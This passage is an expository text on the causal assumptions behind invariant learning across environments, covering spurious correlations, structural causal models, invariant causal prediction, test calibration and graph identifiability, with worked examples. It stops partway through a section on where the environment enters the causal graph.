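# Causal assumptions behind learning from several environments, and what fails when the environments are hidden

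## Environments, spurious correlations and structural causal models

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a predictor on data from several sources, such as hospitals, years, cameras or regions, and try to keep only the relations between input and label that hold in all of them. The rationale is that a relation that holds in every source seen so far has a good chance of holding in a new one. The theory comes mostly from causal inference and rests on assumptions about what differs between the sources and what stays the same. Those assumptions are much harder to use when nobody recorded which source each example came from.

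Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed the problem with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on images from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Much of the higher score could have come from recognizing the hospital system, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, without looking at the images, scored 0.861. A separate network identified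 which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospital systems. When the rate was 5% in each, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be noise.

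Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the pooled images, and this average depends only on how often features and labels occur together in the pool. A token that predicts pneumonia therefore lowers the loss as much as an equally predictive shadow on the lung, even though the token's relationship to pneumonia would be different at another hospital. Held-out images from the same hospitals do not reveal the problem, because they contain the same mixture.

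More data would solve the problem in some cases of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every group of training images perfectly, but on new images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, discusses a similar case, cows on grass and cows on beaches, and points out that the animal's shape predicts the label better than the background does, so ordinary training with unlimited data would settle on the shape. The causal theory addresses a harder case, in which the unstable feature is the better predictor however much data there is.

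Larger models have not solved this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. Models with more parameters did better on a standard recognition benchmark (rank correlation 0.68). But parameter count had almost no correlation (0.05) with performance on the worst-classified group in a set of car pictures where both the background and a nearby object are misleading. The amount of training data still had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on that group, which fits the idea that variety in the data matters more here than model capacity.

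### Environments and the worst-case goal

An environment is a condition under which data are collected, with its own joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ of input $X$ and label $Y$. Here $e$ denotes a particular environment, and $E$ denotes the environment as a random variable. An environment label records which environment an example came from. An environment is hidden if it shaped the data but nobody kept its environment label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, to show how easily environment labels are lost. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them. This made the training and test sets alike but discarded the information about what was stable across writers.

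An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this as $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$, which means that once the feature $\phi(X)$ is known, the environment gives no further information about the label. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes with the environment.

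Invariance in this sense requires more than good ranking. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) moved a network from the NIH to Stanford, and its average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the decision threshold chosen on NIH data, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still tended to rank patients with a finding above those without it, but a given score now corresponded to a different chance of disease.

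Write $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ for the risk of a predictor $f$, its expected loss in environment $e$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary training described above, minimizes the average loss on the pooled data. Invariant learning usually has a different goal:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and also those the predictor may meet later. One can object to the maximum. A single very noisy environment may dominate it, and someone who knew how likely each environment was could minimize the expected risk instead. Arjovsky grants both points but doubts that such probabilities are often to be had. If future environments really do come from the same distribution as the training ones, and only average performance matters, Arjovsky's advice is to use ERM.

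The maximum is over unseen environments, so no algorithm can minimize it directly. One substitute is to minimize the worst risk among the training environments. Arjovsky shows that, under regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. This substitute therefore reweights the data and gives no reason to drop a feature that works well in all the training environments but fails elsewhere.

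### Structural causal models

Getting from seen to unseen environments takes an assumption about how environments can differ, and a structural causal model (SCM) is a way of stating one. It has one equation per variable,

$$V_i = f_i(\text{Pa}(V_i), N_i),$$

where $\text{Pa}(V_i)$ are the direct causes, or parents, of $V_i$ and the noise terms $N_i$ are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which here has no cycles. The descendants of a variable are all those one can reach from it by following arrows. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Severe illness, for instance, makes pneumonia more likely and also makes it more likely that staff bring a portable scanner to the bed. If a model omits a confounder, the noise terms of the variables it affects are no longer independent.

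Arjovsky's thesis has a three-variable example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, in which all noise is standard normal:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = \beta_e Y + N_2.$$

Only the coefficient $\beta_e$ depends on the environment. Using $X_1$ alone, the best prediction of $Y$ is $X_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. Using both inputs, the best prediction is $(X_1 + \beta_e X_2)/(1 + \beta_e^2)$, with an error of $1/(1 + \beta_e^2)$. At $\beta_e = 10$ that is about 0.01, a hundredth of the error from $X_1$ alone, so ERM will rely on $X_2$ even with infinite data. In an environment where $\beta_e = -10$, the rule fitted at $\beta_e = 10$ has an error of about 7.9, compared with 1 for the rule that uses only $X_1$, and its error grows without limit as $\beta_e$ falls further.

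Arjovsky's two training environments have $\beta_e = 10$ and $\beta_e = 20$. The best weight on $X_2$ is 10/101 in the first and 20/401 in the second. This change is evidence that $X_2$ is spurious, but only someone who can tell the two environments apart can see it.

The same conclusion follows from the graph without arithmetic. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the distribution of the other. To check this on a graph, one traces every path between the two variables, ignoring arrow directions, and sees whether it is blocked. A chain $A \to C \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow C \to B$ transmits dependence until one conditions on $C$, which blocks the path. A collider $A \to C \leftarrow B$ blocks the path unless one conditions on $C$ or a descendant of $C$. For example, suppose that disease makes images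 brighter, and that one of two scanners does too. Among bright images, those from the other scanner are then more likely to show disease. If every path is blocked, the variables are conditionally independent in any distribution the SCM can produce. This rule is called d-separation. The converse needs a further assumption, faithfulness, which rules out dependences that cancel exactly.

We can add $E$ to the example, with arrows into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and none into $Y$. Conditioning on $X_1$ blocks the path $E \to X_1 \to Y$. The path $E \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$ has a collider at $X_2$, so it stays blocked unless we also condition on $X_2$. Therefore $Y \perp E \mid X_1$, but adding $X_2$ to the predictor breaks this independence.

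### Interventions and modularity

A do-intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example, $do(X_2 = 3)$ replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 = 3$. Setting a variable is different from observing it. With $\beta_e = 1$, the expected value of $Y$ is 2 after observing $X_2 = 3$, because a high $X_2$ is evidence of a high $Y$, but it is 0, the ordinary mean of $Y$, after setting $X_2$ to 3, because $X_2$ has no influence on $Y$. For the cause $X_1$, the expected value of $Y$ is 3 whether $X_1 = 3$ is observed or set.

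Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment as the result of replacing one or more equations of a shared SCM. A replacement can set a variable to a fixed value or, less drastically, keep the variable's parents and change a coefficient or the size of the noise, as when $\beta_e$ goes from 10 to 20.

All of this relies on modularity, the assumption that changing one equation leaves the others as they were. Invariant learning depends on one part of this assumption, that no environment changes the label's equation. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) states that the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is the same in every environment if the function $f_Y$ and the distribution of the noise in $Y$ stay the same and that noise is independent of the parents. An unobserved confounder of $Y$ and one of its parents violates the last condition. Arjovsky and colleagues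 require only that the mean of $Y$ given its parents stay fixed, and let the variance of the noise in $Y$ change within a finite range. That is enough for least-squares prediction, but the full conditional distribution may then change between environments, which would break the independence $Y \perp E \mid X_1$.

Real data can break modularity in ordinary ways. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH's. Because the labelling rule differed between the two hospital systems, even a perfect reading of the lungs would have had a different relation to the label in each.

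The assumption came into machine learning from economics. Pearl's *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014) credits Haavelmo with the first procedure, in 1943, for computing the effect of a policy from a system of equations. Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. He modified the equation for income and kept those for consumption and private investment. In 1960 Strotz and Wold simplified this step to "wiping out" the equation altogether. In the 1990s Pearl and others translated it into graphs as the removal of all arrows into the manipulated variable, which is today's do-operator.

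Economists used "autonomy" to mean an equation's capacity to stay the same when other parts of the system change. Kawalec, in *O źródłach i meta-zasadach wnioskowań przyczynowych*, finds a likely earlier origin of the idea in a paper by Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo connected autonomy to prediction in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, where he said that the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of $y$ for a given $x$, may carry over from the past to a new economic regime. Likewise, in the three-variable example, the coefficient of $X_1$ in the equation for $Y$ is 1 in every environment, while the expected $Y$ for a given $X_2$ changes.

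### What data can and cannot settle

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of what one observes, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. When it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. Consider two models with independent normal noise of mean zero:

- Model A: $X = N$ and $Y = X + M$, where both noise terms have variance 1.
- Model B: $Y = M'$ and $X = Y/2 + N'$, where the noise terms have variances 2 and 1/2.

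Both models give $X$ a variance of 1, $Y$ a variance of 2 and the pair a covariance of 1, so their data are indistinguishable. Yet under $do(X = 3)$ the mean of $Y$ is 3 in model A and 0 in model B. Pearl concludes that causal effects are not properties of a joint distribution, and criticizes a leading econometrics textbook for still describing them as if they were.

A second environment can distinguish the two models. Suppose the variance of $X$ increases while the equation for $Y$ stays the same. The slope of $Y$ on $X$ is still 1 in model A, but in model B it drops to 1/2 if the variance of $N'$ rises from 1/2 to 3/2. This inference depends on knowing that the equation for $Y$ is the same in both environments.

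People often confuse three questions about invariant learning: whether a stable predictor exists, whether the data determine it, and whether an algorithm finds it. A stable predictor exists, regardless of what data anyone has collected, if modularity holds and the inputs contain the label's direct causes, with no confounding between those causes and the label.

Whether the data identify the direct causes depends on the environments. If $\beta_e$ had been 10 in both training environments, the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ would have looked as invariant as $X_1$ alone. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set of variables under two conditions. Invariance across the environments must fail for every set that contains a descendant of the label, and for every set that leaves out a direct cause. The three-variable example, with only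 $\beta_e$ varying, meets the first condition but not the second. The distribution of $Y$ never changes, so a predictor that uses no inputs is also invariant, though useless. This matters for invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for causes by testing which sets of variables are invariant.

Even when the data determine the right predictor, an algorithm can fail to learn it. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They knew the group of every training image and minimized the worst group's loss directly. The worst group's test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, because a network that fits all its training data perfectly is already optimal for both objectives. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, minimizing the worst group's loss raised that accuracy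 to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, faces both difficulties. Lopez-Paz, one of its inventors, concedes that the evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited. This is partly because the optimization problem is non-convex and so hard that practitioners solve an approximation, and partly because a bare label supplies only a few bits per example, which leaves many mechanisms possible. A better optimizer would help with the first problem, but not with data that several predictors fit equally well.

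## What labelled environments identify

With environment labels, one can estimate the relation between features and label separately in each environment and see which relations stay the same. How much this reveals about the direct causes of the label depends on what the environments change, as a small Gaussian model shows:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, v), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, 1), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, s).$$

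As before, $X_1$ is the direct cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it, but now the environments can change only the variances $v$ and $s$. To predict $Y$ from both features, note that $Y$ has mean $X_1$ and variance 1 once $X_1$ is known, and that $X_2$ is a measurement of $Y$ with error variance $s$. Weighting each piece of information by the inverse of its variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \frac{s}{1+s} X_1 + \frac{1}{1+s} X_2 .$$

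The weights depend on $s$ but not on $v$. The same calculation for every set of features gives four cases:

| Features used | Mean of $Y$ given them | Variance of $Y$ given them | Changes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $v+1$ | $v$ |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $1$ | neither |
| $X_2$ | $\frac{v+1}{v+1+s}X_2$ | $\frac{s(v+1)}{v+1+s}$ | $v$ and $s$ |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $\frac{sX_1+X_2}{1+s}$ | $\frac{s}{1+s}$ | $s$ |

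### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a procedure for finding direct causes:

1. For every set $S$ of features, including the empty set, test whether $Y \perp E \mid X_S$. The test has a level $\alpha$, often 0.05, which is the highest probability with which it may reject a true hypothesis.
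2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the intersection of the kept sets, that is, the features that belong to all of them.

The user does not need to know which variables the environments changed, or how. For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to the data outside an environment and checks whether its errors inside that environment are larger than expected by chance. The second, faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals in each environment with those in the remaining data.

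Suppose the Gaussian example has enough data that every test gives the correct result. If the environments change both $v$ and $s$, only $\{X_1\}$ passes, and the method returns $X_1$. If they change only $s$, the empty set also passes, because the distribution of $Y$ never changes. Their intersection is empty, so the method returns no variables, even though both sets that contain $X_2$ fail.

If the environments change only $v$, the sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ both pass. Their intersection is correctly $\{X_1\}$, but nothing in the data shows that $X_2$ is spurious. This matters to anyone who wants a predictor instead of a list of causes, because the larger set predicts better. At $s = 1$ its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for $X_1$ alone. If $s$ later rises to 9, the predictor fitted to both variables at $s = 1$ has an error of 2.5, while the error of $X_1$ alone is still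 1.

### The coverage guarantee

With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every feature that the method returns is a direct cause of $Y$. The proof is short. Write $\text{PA}(Y)$ for the set of direct causes. If modularity holds and nothing confounds $Y$ with its direct causes, then for any set $A$ of values of $Y$

$$P_e(Y \in A \mid X_{\text{PA}(Y)} = x) = P(f_Y(x, N_Y) \in A),$$

and the right-hand side does not depend on $e$. So $\text{PA}(Y)$ is an invariant set, and a test of level $\alpha$ keeps it with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Whenever the test keeps it, $\text{PA}(Y)$ is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain a feature that one of its members lacks.

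With $p$ features there are $2^p$ tests, but the argument uses only the test of the true set of direct causes, so no multiple-testing correction is needed. Wrongly keeping some other set can only shrink the output. The proof holds however little the environments differ. If they do not differ at all, every set passes, including the empty one, and the method returns the empty set. But the guarantee depends on modularity. If an environment acts on $Y$ itself, the direct causes may not be an invariant set.

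The method can also give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by taking the union of the intervals from all the kept sets. Their coverage is at least $1 - 2\alpha$, because the test rejects $\text{PA}(Y)$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and the interval for $\text{PA}(Y)$ misses the true coefficients with probability at most $\alpha$.

Because the method is so cautious, it often misses causes. Peters and colleagues simulated linear Gaussian models in 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. Their method kept the probability of a false inclusion at or below 0.05 in every setting, while every competing method reached 0.4 or more in some settings. But their method had the highest rate of recovering exactly the right set in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

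Peters and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They used two thirds of these strains at a time and kept the rest to check the predictions. A predicted cause counted as correct if deleting that gene pushed the activity of the gene it was predicted to affect into the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. Six of the method's eight predictions were correct, compared with 9.2% of random guesses and at most two of the top eight predictions from each competing method. Eight predictions is a small sample, and the check does not separate direct causes from indirect ones. When they loosened a requirement on how well the model had to fit, they got 21 predictions, of which nine were correct.

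Environments can also come from splitting one data set by a recorded variable, as long as $Y$ does not influence that variable. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of obtaining a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero.

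### Which sets are invariant

The guarantee does not cover when the method finds all the direct causes. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues proved that the method finds them all, given unlimited data, if for every feature some environment intervenes on that feature alone. The intervention can set the feature to a value other than its usual mean, or change the mean or variance of its noise. If one direct cause is itself an effect of all the others, a single environment that intervenes on it is enough to identify the whole set for almost all values of the coefficients.

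The requirement about the mean rules out exact cancellations. Suppose $A = N_A$, $B = -A + N_B$ and $Y = A + B + N_Y$, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ have the same distribution with mean zero. Without intervention, $A + B$ equals $N_B$. Under $do(A = 0)$ it is still $N_B$, and under $do(B = 0)$ it is $N_A$. $Y$ therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes even though each cause has been intervened on.

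*What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes the invariant sets exactly, without assuming linearity. Under conditions discussed below, they are

$$\{\, S : \text{PA}(Y) \subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ S \text{ contains no descendant of } Y \,\}.$$

Half of this follows from modularity alone. Given its direct causes $\text{PA}(Y)$, $Y$ is independent of its other non-descendants. Adding any of these to $\text{PA}(Y)$ leaves the conditional distribution of $Y$ unchanged, so the larger set is also invariant. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set but not the only one.

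The other half, that no other sets are invariant, requires the two conditions on the environments given earlier. The paper calls them descendant activation (no set containing a descendant of $Y$ is invariant) and parent activation (no set omitting a direct cause of $Y$ is invariant).

These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that it does not derive them from weaker assumptions about the graph. They are still useful because they can fail separately, with different consequences. In the Gaussian example, changing $s$ provides descendant activation and changing $v$ provides parent activation. Parent activation alone is enough for the intersection of the invariant sets to equal $\text{PA}(Y)$, because every invariant set then contains all the direct causes and $\text{PA}(Y)$ is itself invariant. Descendant activation matters for methods that look for the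 best predictor among the invariant ones, including those that learn a representation instead of choosing among given features.

The paper also offers simpler conditions meant to guarantee these two. For descendant activation, each descendant of $Y$ should have some environment that changes an equation on a directed path from $Y$ to it. For parent activation, each direct cause should have some environment that shifts its distribution given the other direct causes, in a way that does not cancel out. The condition for parent activation is too weak when the data also include a cause of a direct cause. Suppose that $X_1 = X_0 + N(0, v)$ and that the environments change only the variance of $X_0$. The distributions of $X_1$ and $Y$ both shift. Yet $Y$ given $X_0$ has mean $X_0$ and variance $v + 1$ in every environment, so $\{X_0\}$ and $\{X_1\}$ both pass, and their intersection is empty. To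 rule out $\{X_0\}$, some environment has to change the equation of $X_1$ itself.

The effect of a shift on $Y$ can also disappear if $f_Y$ levels off. When a large shift in one cause pushes $f_Y$ into its flat region, changes in the other causes no longer affect $Y$, and sets that omit those causes can look invariant. No check on the data alone can rule this out.

### Calibration and sample size

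If the test rejects $\text{PA}(Y)$ with probability $q$, the proof guarantees coverage of $1 - q$, whatever the nominal level. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* measured $q$ for five test designs at a nominal level of 0.05. It used simulated data with 10 features, 2,000 observations and five environments, in which interventions shifted the features by 2 units. $\text{PA}(Y)$ was invariant by construction, so every rejection of it was a Type I error. The last column gives the power to reject a set of all the direct causes plus one descendant.

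| Test design | Type I error, linear $f_Y$ | Type I error, unbounded nonlinear $f_Y$ | Type I error, bounded nonlinear $f_Y$ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, observations grouped by predicted value | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, observations grouped by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.280 |
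| The same, with a linear correction in each group | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.160 |

The first design fits one regression to the pooled data, groups observations with similar predicted values, and compares the residuals within each group across environments. Very different features can give similar predictions, so the mix of features within each group still differs across environments. This makes the test falsely detect a change in the relation to $Y$. With an error rate of 0.493, a nominal 95% guarantee is actually about 51%.

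The generalised covariance measure predicts both $Y$ and the environment from the features, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. In these simulations it nearly always rejected the true causes. The paper attributes this to a lack of overlap between environments. Strong interventions move them so far apart that the features almost determine the environment, which makes predicting the environment a badly behaved problem. This is probably only part of the explanation, because weakening the regularization of the regressions lowered the error rate from 1.000 to 0.133.

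The paper adopts the fourth design, which groups observations by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group. With 150 repetitions, the standard error at a true rate of 0.05 is about 0.018, so error rates of 0.067 and 0.060 are compatible with the nominal level, while 0.087 is about two standard errors above it. However, when a descendant is added to the direct causes, the test misses it 72% of the time. These misses don't harm the intersection of the sets that pass, but they would harm a method that predicts from the largest or most accurate of those sets.

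Environments have to differ for invariance to be informative, but they also have to overlap, because $P(Y \mid X_S = x)$ can only be compared at values of $x$ that occur in more than one environment. Some conflict between these requirements is unavoidable, and no test can make up for missing overlap.

A second experiment checked the characterization itself on eight random models, each with eight features and three direct causes. With 2,000 observations, the test accepted $\text{PA}(Y)$ in every model and rejected all its strict subsets. It also accepted 92% of the sets made by adding a non-descendant to $\text{PA}(Y)$, which confirms that the direct causes are not the only invariant set. The test made all the necessary decisions correctly, accepting $\text{PA}(Y)$ and rejecting every smaller set, in three of the eight models with 500 observations and in seven with 2,000.

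The last experiments were harder, with 1,000 features and four direct causes. A preliminary regression selected 10 candidates, and the invariance test then checked their subsets. The score was the number of features in both the returned set and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them. With 2,000 observations, the intersection of the accepted sets scored 0.41 with no false features, and the smallest accepted set scored 0.50 with 0.62 false features per run. The linear method of Peters and colleagues scored 0.50 with no false features, so the more general test did not improve on it here. The preliminary regression alone scored 0.62, but with one false feature per run. Invariance testing therefore reduced the number of false features but did not improve the overlap with the true set.

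With 1,000 observations, even the intersection contained 0.38 false features per run, because the test sometimes rejected $\text{PA}(Y)$. Removing parent activation lowered the intersection's score, as the theory predicts. The score was 0.41 when every environment other than the baseline perturbed all the direct causes, 0.15 when each cause was perturbed in just one environment, and 0.03 when none was ever perturbed. All these numbers are averages over only eight runs.

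### Mixed-integer and Bayesian versions

Testing every set becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since 30 features have over a billion subsets. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) avoid testing them all. They call a set invariant if regressing $Y$ on it gives the same least-squares coefficients and the same mean squared error in every environment.

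Both requirements matter. In the Gaussian example, the coefficient of $Y$ on $X_2$ is 2/3 at both $v = 1, s = 1$ and $v = 3, s = 2$, but the error doubles from 2/3 to 4/3. Checking only the residuals from a pooled regression can also fail. If the slope of $Y$ on some feature is 1 in one environment and $-1$ in another, with equal amounts of data and the same spread, the pooled slope is 0 and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both environments.

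Zhang and colleagues define a score that measures how far a set is from invariance. To test whether a feature is a direct cause, they find the lowest score among all sets that exclude it. If that score is too high to be chance, every invariant set must contain the feature, so it belongs to $\text{PA}(Y)$. This is the intersection rule applied to one feature at a time. The search uses a yes-or-no variable for each feature and discards whole groups of sets once it can show that none of them could have the lowest score. It also bounds how far the lowest score found so far could be from the true minimum. The bound matters because stopping early might miss an invariant set and lead to a false conclusion that the feature is a cause. In their experiments, the procedure found more of the causes than the original method while keeping false discoveries under control. The theory covers only linear models,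 and its error control is a large-sample result.

A second procedure in the same paper minimizes the sum of the score and the prediction error. It is meant to recover all the direct causes at once, so unlike the feature-by-feature test, it needs environments diverse enough to identify them.

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model the spurious features instead of only testing for them. Each feature either has a single coefficient in the equation for $Y$, shared by all environments, or depends on $Y$ through a separate coefficient in each environment. The posterior distribution shows which of the two fits better. Their identifiability conditions match the two activation conditions. In the Gaussian example, they guarantee that leaving out $X_1$ is detectable if $v$ changes, and that adding $X_2$ is detectable if $1/s$ changes.

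Their simulations separate the benefit of diversity from that of sample size. Three environments with 25 observations each, the third with all the spurious coefficients reversed, gave better recovery than two identical environments with 50 each. When there was only one direct cause, identical environments gave poor recovery at every sample size they tried. With two or three causes, recovery from identical environments improved with more data. Since invariance cannot explain this improvement, it probably comes from the model's extra assumption that the direct causes are independent of one another, which helps to tell them apart from effects of $Y$ even within one environment.

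Invariant supersets are again a problem when some features are unrelated to $Y$. The posterior then concentrates on sets that contain all the direct causes and possibly some unrelated features, and ordinary feature selection has to remove the unrelated ones. In tests with 10 features, two direct causes and 50 observations per environment, the method recovered the exact set more often than invariant causal prediction and the other methods compared. This comparison favours the method because the data came from a model close to the one it assumes.

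### Recovering the whole graph

All these methods look for the direct causes of one variable. If the environments change more, they can identify the entire causal graph. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proved that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough, however many variables there are, when all the noise is Gaussian and each auxiliary environment changes the variance of every noise term. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, removed the Gaussian assumption. Their theorem assumes that:

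- the graph has no cycles, and there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias;
- the equations are the same in all environments, and only the distributions of the noise terms change;
- the map from the noise terms to the observed variables is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- faithfulness holds, in a form extended to the quantities used in the proof;
- every noise term changes in the auxiliary environments, and the changes do not line up in a special way that hides the graph.

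Write $p^0$ for the density of the observed variables in the base environment and $p^1, p^2$ for their densities in the auxiliary ones. For each variable $x_i$, consider the ratio

$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial_{x_i}\left[\log p^0(x) - \log p^1(x)\right]}{\partial_{x_i}\left[\log p^0(x) - \log p^2(x)\right]}.$$

Each log density is the sum of a term for the noise densities and a term for how the equations stretch or compress space. The equations are the same in every environment, so the second term cancels in the differences between log densities. If a variable has no effects, only its own noise term depends on it, so the derivative of each difference with respect to that variable is a factor from the equations times a function of that noise. The proof uses two auxiliary environments so that this factor cancels when one derivative is divided by the other. The resulting ratio depends only on the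 variable's own noise and is therefore independent of all the other variables. For a variable that has effects, the ratio generally depends on the others. One can therefore find a variable without effects, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order. Standard methods then recover the arrows.

The first two variables of the Gaussian example show this concretely. Let the noise in $Y$ have variance $u$ instead of 1, and write $u_e$ and $v_e$ for the variances in environment $e$. Up to a constant,

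$$\log p^0 - \log p^e = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[x_1^2\left(\tfrac{1}{v_0} - \tfrac{1}{v_e}\right) + (y - x_1)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{u_0} - \tfrac{1}{u_e}\right)\right].$$

The derivative with respect to $y$ is $-(y - x_1)(1/u_0 - 1/u_e)$. The ratio of this derivative for $e = 1$ to that for $e = 2$ is constant, which identifies $Y$ as the variable with no effects. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ depends on both $x_1$ and $y - x_1$, and so does the corresponding ratio, unless the changes in $u$ and $v$ are proportional in a particular way.

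The calculation needs the noise of every variable to change, including that of $Y$. If $u$ never changes, the ratio for $Y$ is zero divided by zero. Invariant causal prediction applies to a different kind of data, because it requires the mechanism of $Y$, including its noise, to stay the same. If $u$ changes, the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ changes too, and the test should reject even the true cause.

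So far, the evidence that this works in practice comes from synthetic data. Montagna and Locatello generated random graphs with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations in each of three environments, and measured the share of true arrows that the estimated order ruled out. That share was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20, while four established methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. In Montagna's earlier experiments, the method for Gaussian noise handled up to 50 variables when the equations were linear, but scaled poorly when they were nonlinear, so those tests stopped at five variables. Some noise terms will often stay the same across real environments. This can be detected from the data, but how much of the graph remains identifiable is then an open question.

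## Where the environment enters the causal graph

Invariant causal prediction and related methods look for features $X_S$ that make the label $Y$ independent of the environment $E$ once they are known, written $Y \perp E \mid X_S$. This condition is right if the features cause the label and the environment affects the label only through them. In other causal graphs, even the features worth keeping violate it, and a different distribution stays the same across environments.

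Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which distribution that is. One of their examples is a neural network that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its results varied widely between clinics, probably because of room lighting, ageing cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops, which change the photograph but not the disease. Wang and Veitch write $Z$ for such nuisance factors. A nuisance factor misleads a predictor only if it is correlated with the label $Y$, for example because staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight. Wang and Veitch attribute the correlation to a hidden common cause $U$ of $Z$ and $Y$, and assume that environments differ only in the distribution of $U$.

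Let $X_1$ be the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, such as damaged blood vessels, and $X_2$ the part that $Z$ affects, such as brightness. If $U$ does not confound $X_1$ with $Y$, only three families of graph are possible, and all of them contain $E \to U$ and $Z \to X_2$.

### Features that cause the label

In Wang and Veitch's confounded-descendant graph, $U$ influences $X_1$, and $X_1$ causes $Y$. $U$ also influences $Z$, directly or through $X_1$, and $Y$ may affect $X_2$. An example is predicting a disease from many medical tests, some measuring its causes and others its effects, when patient demographics influence the tests differently at each hospital.

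Conditioning on $X_1$ blocks the path $E \to U \to X_1 \to Y$, and every other path from $E$ to $Y$ contains a collider. So $P(Y \mid X_1)$, and therefore the best predictor of $Y$ from $X_1$, is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction and IRM were designed for this case.

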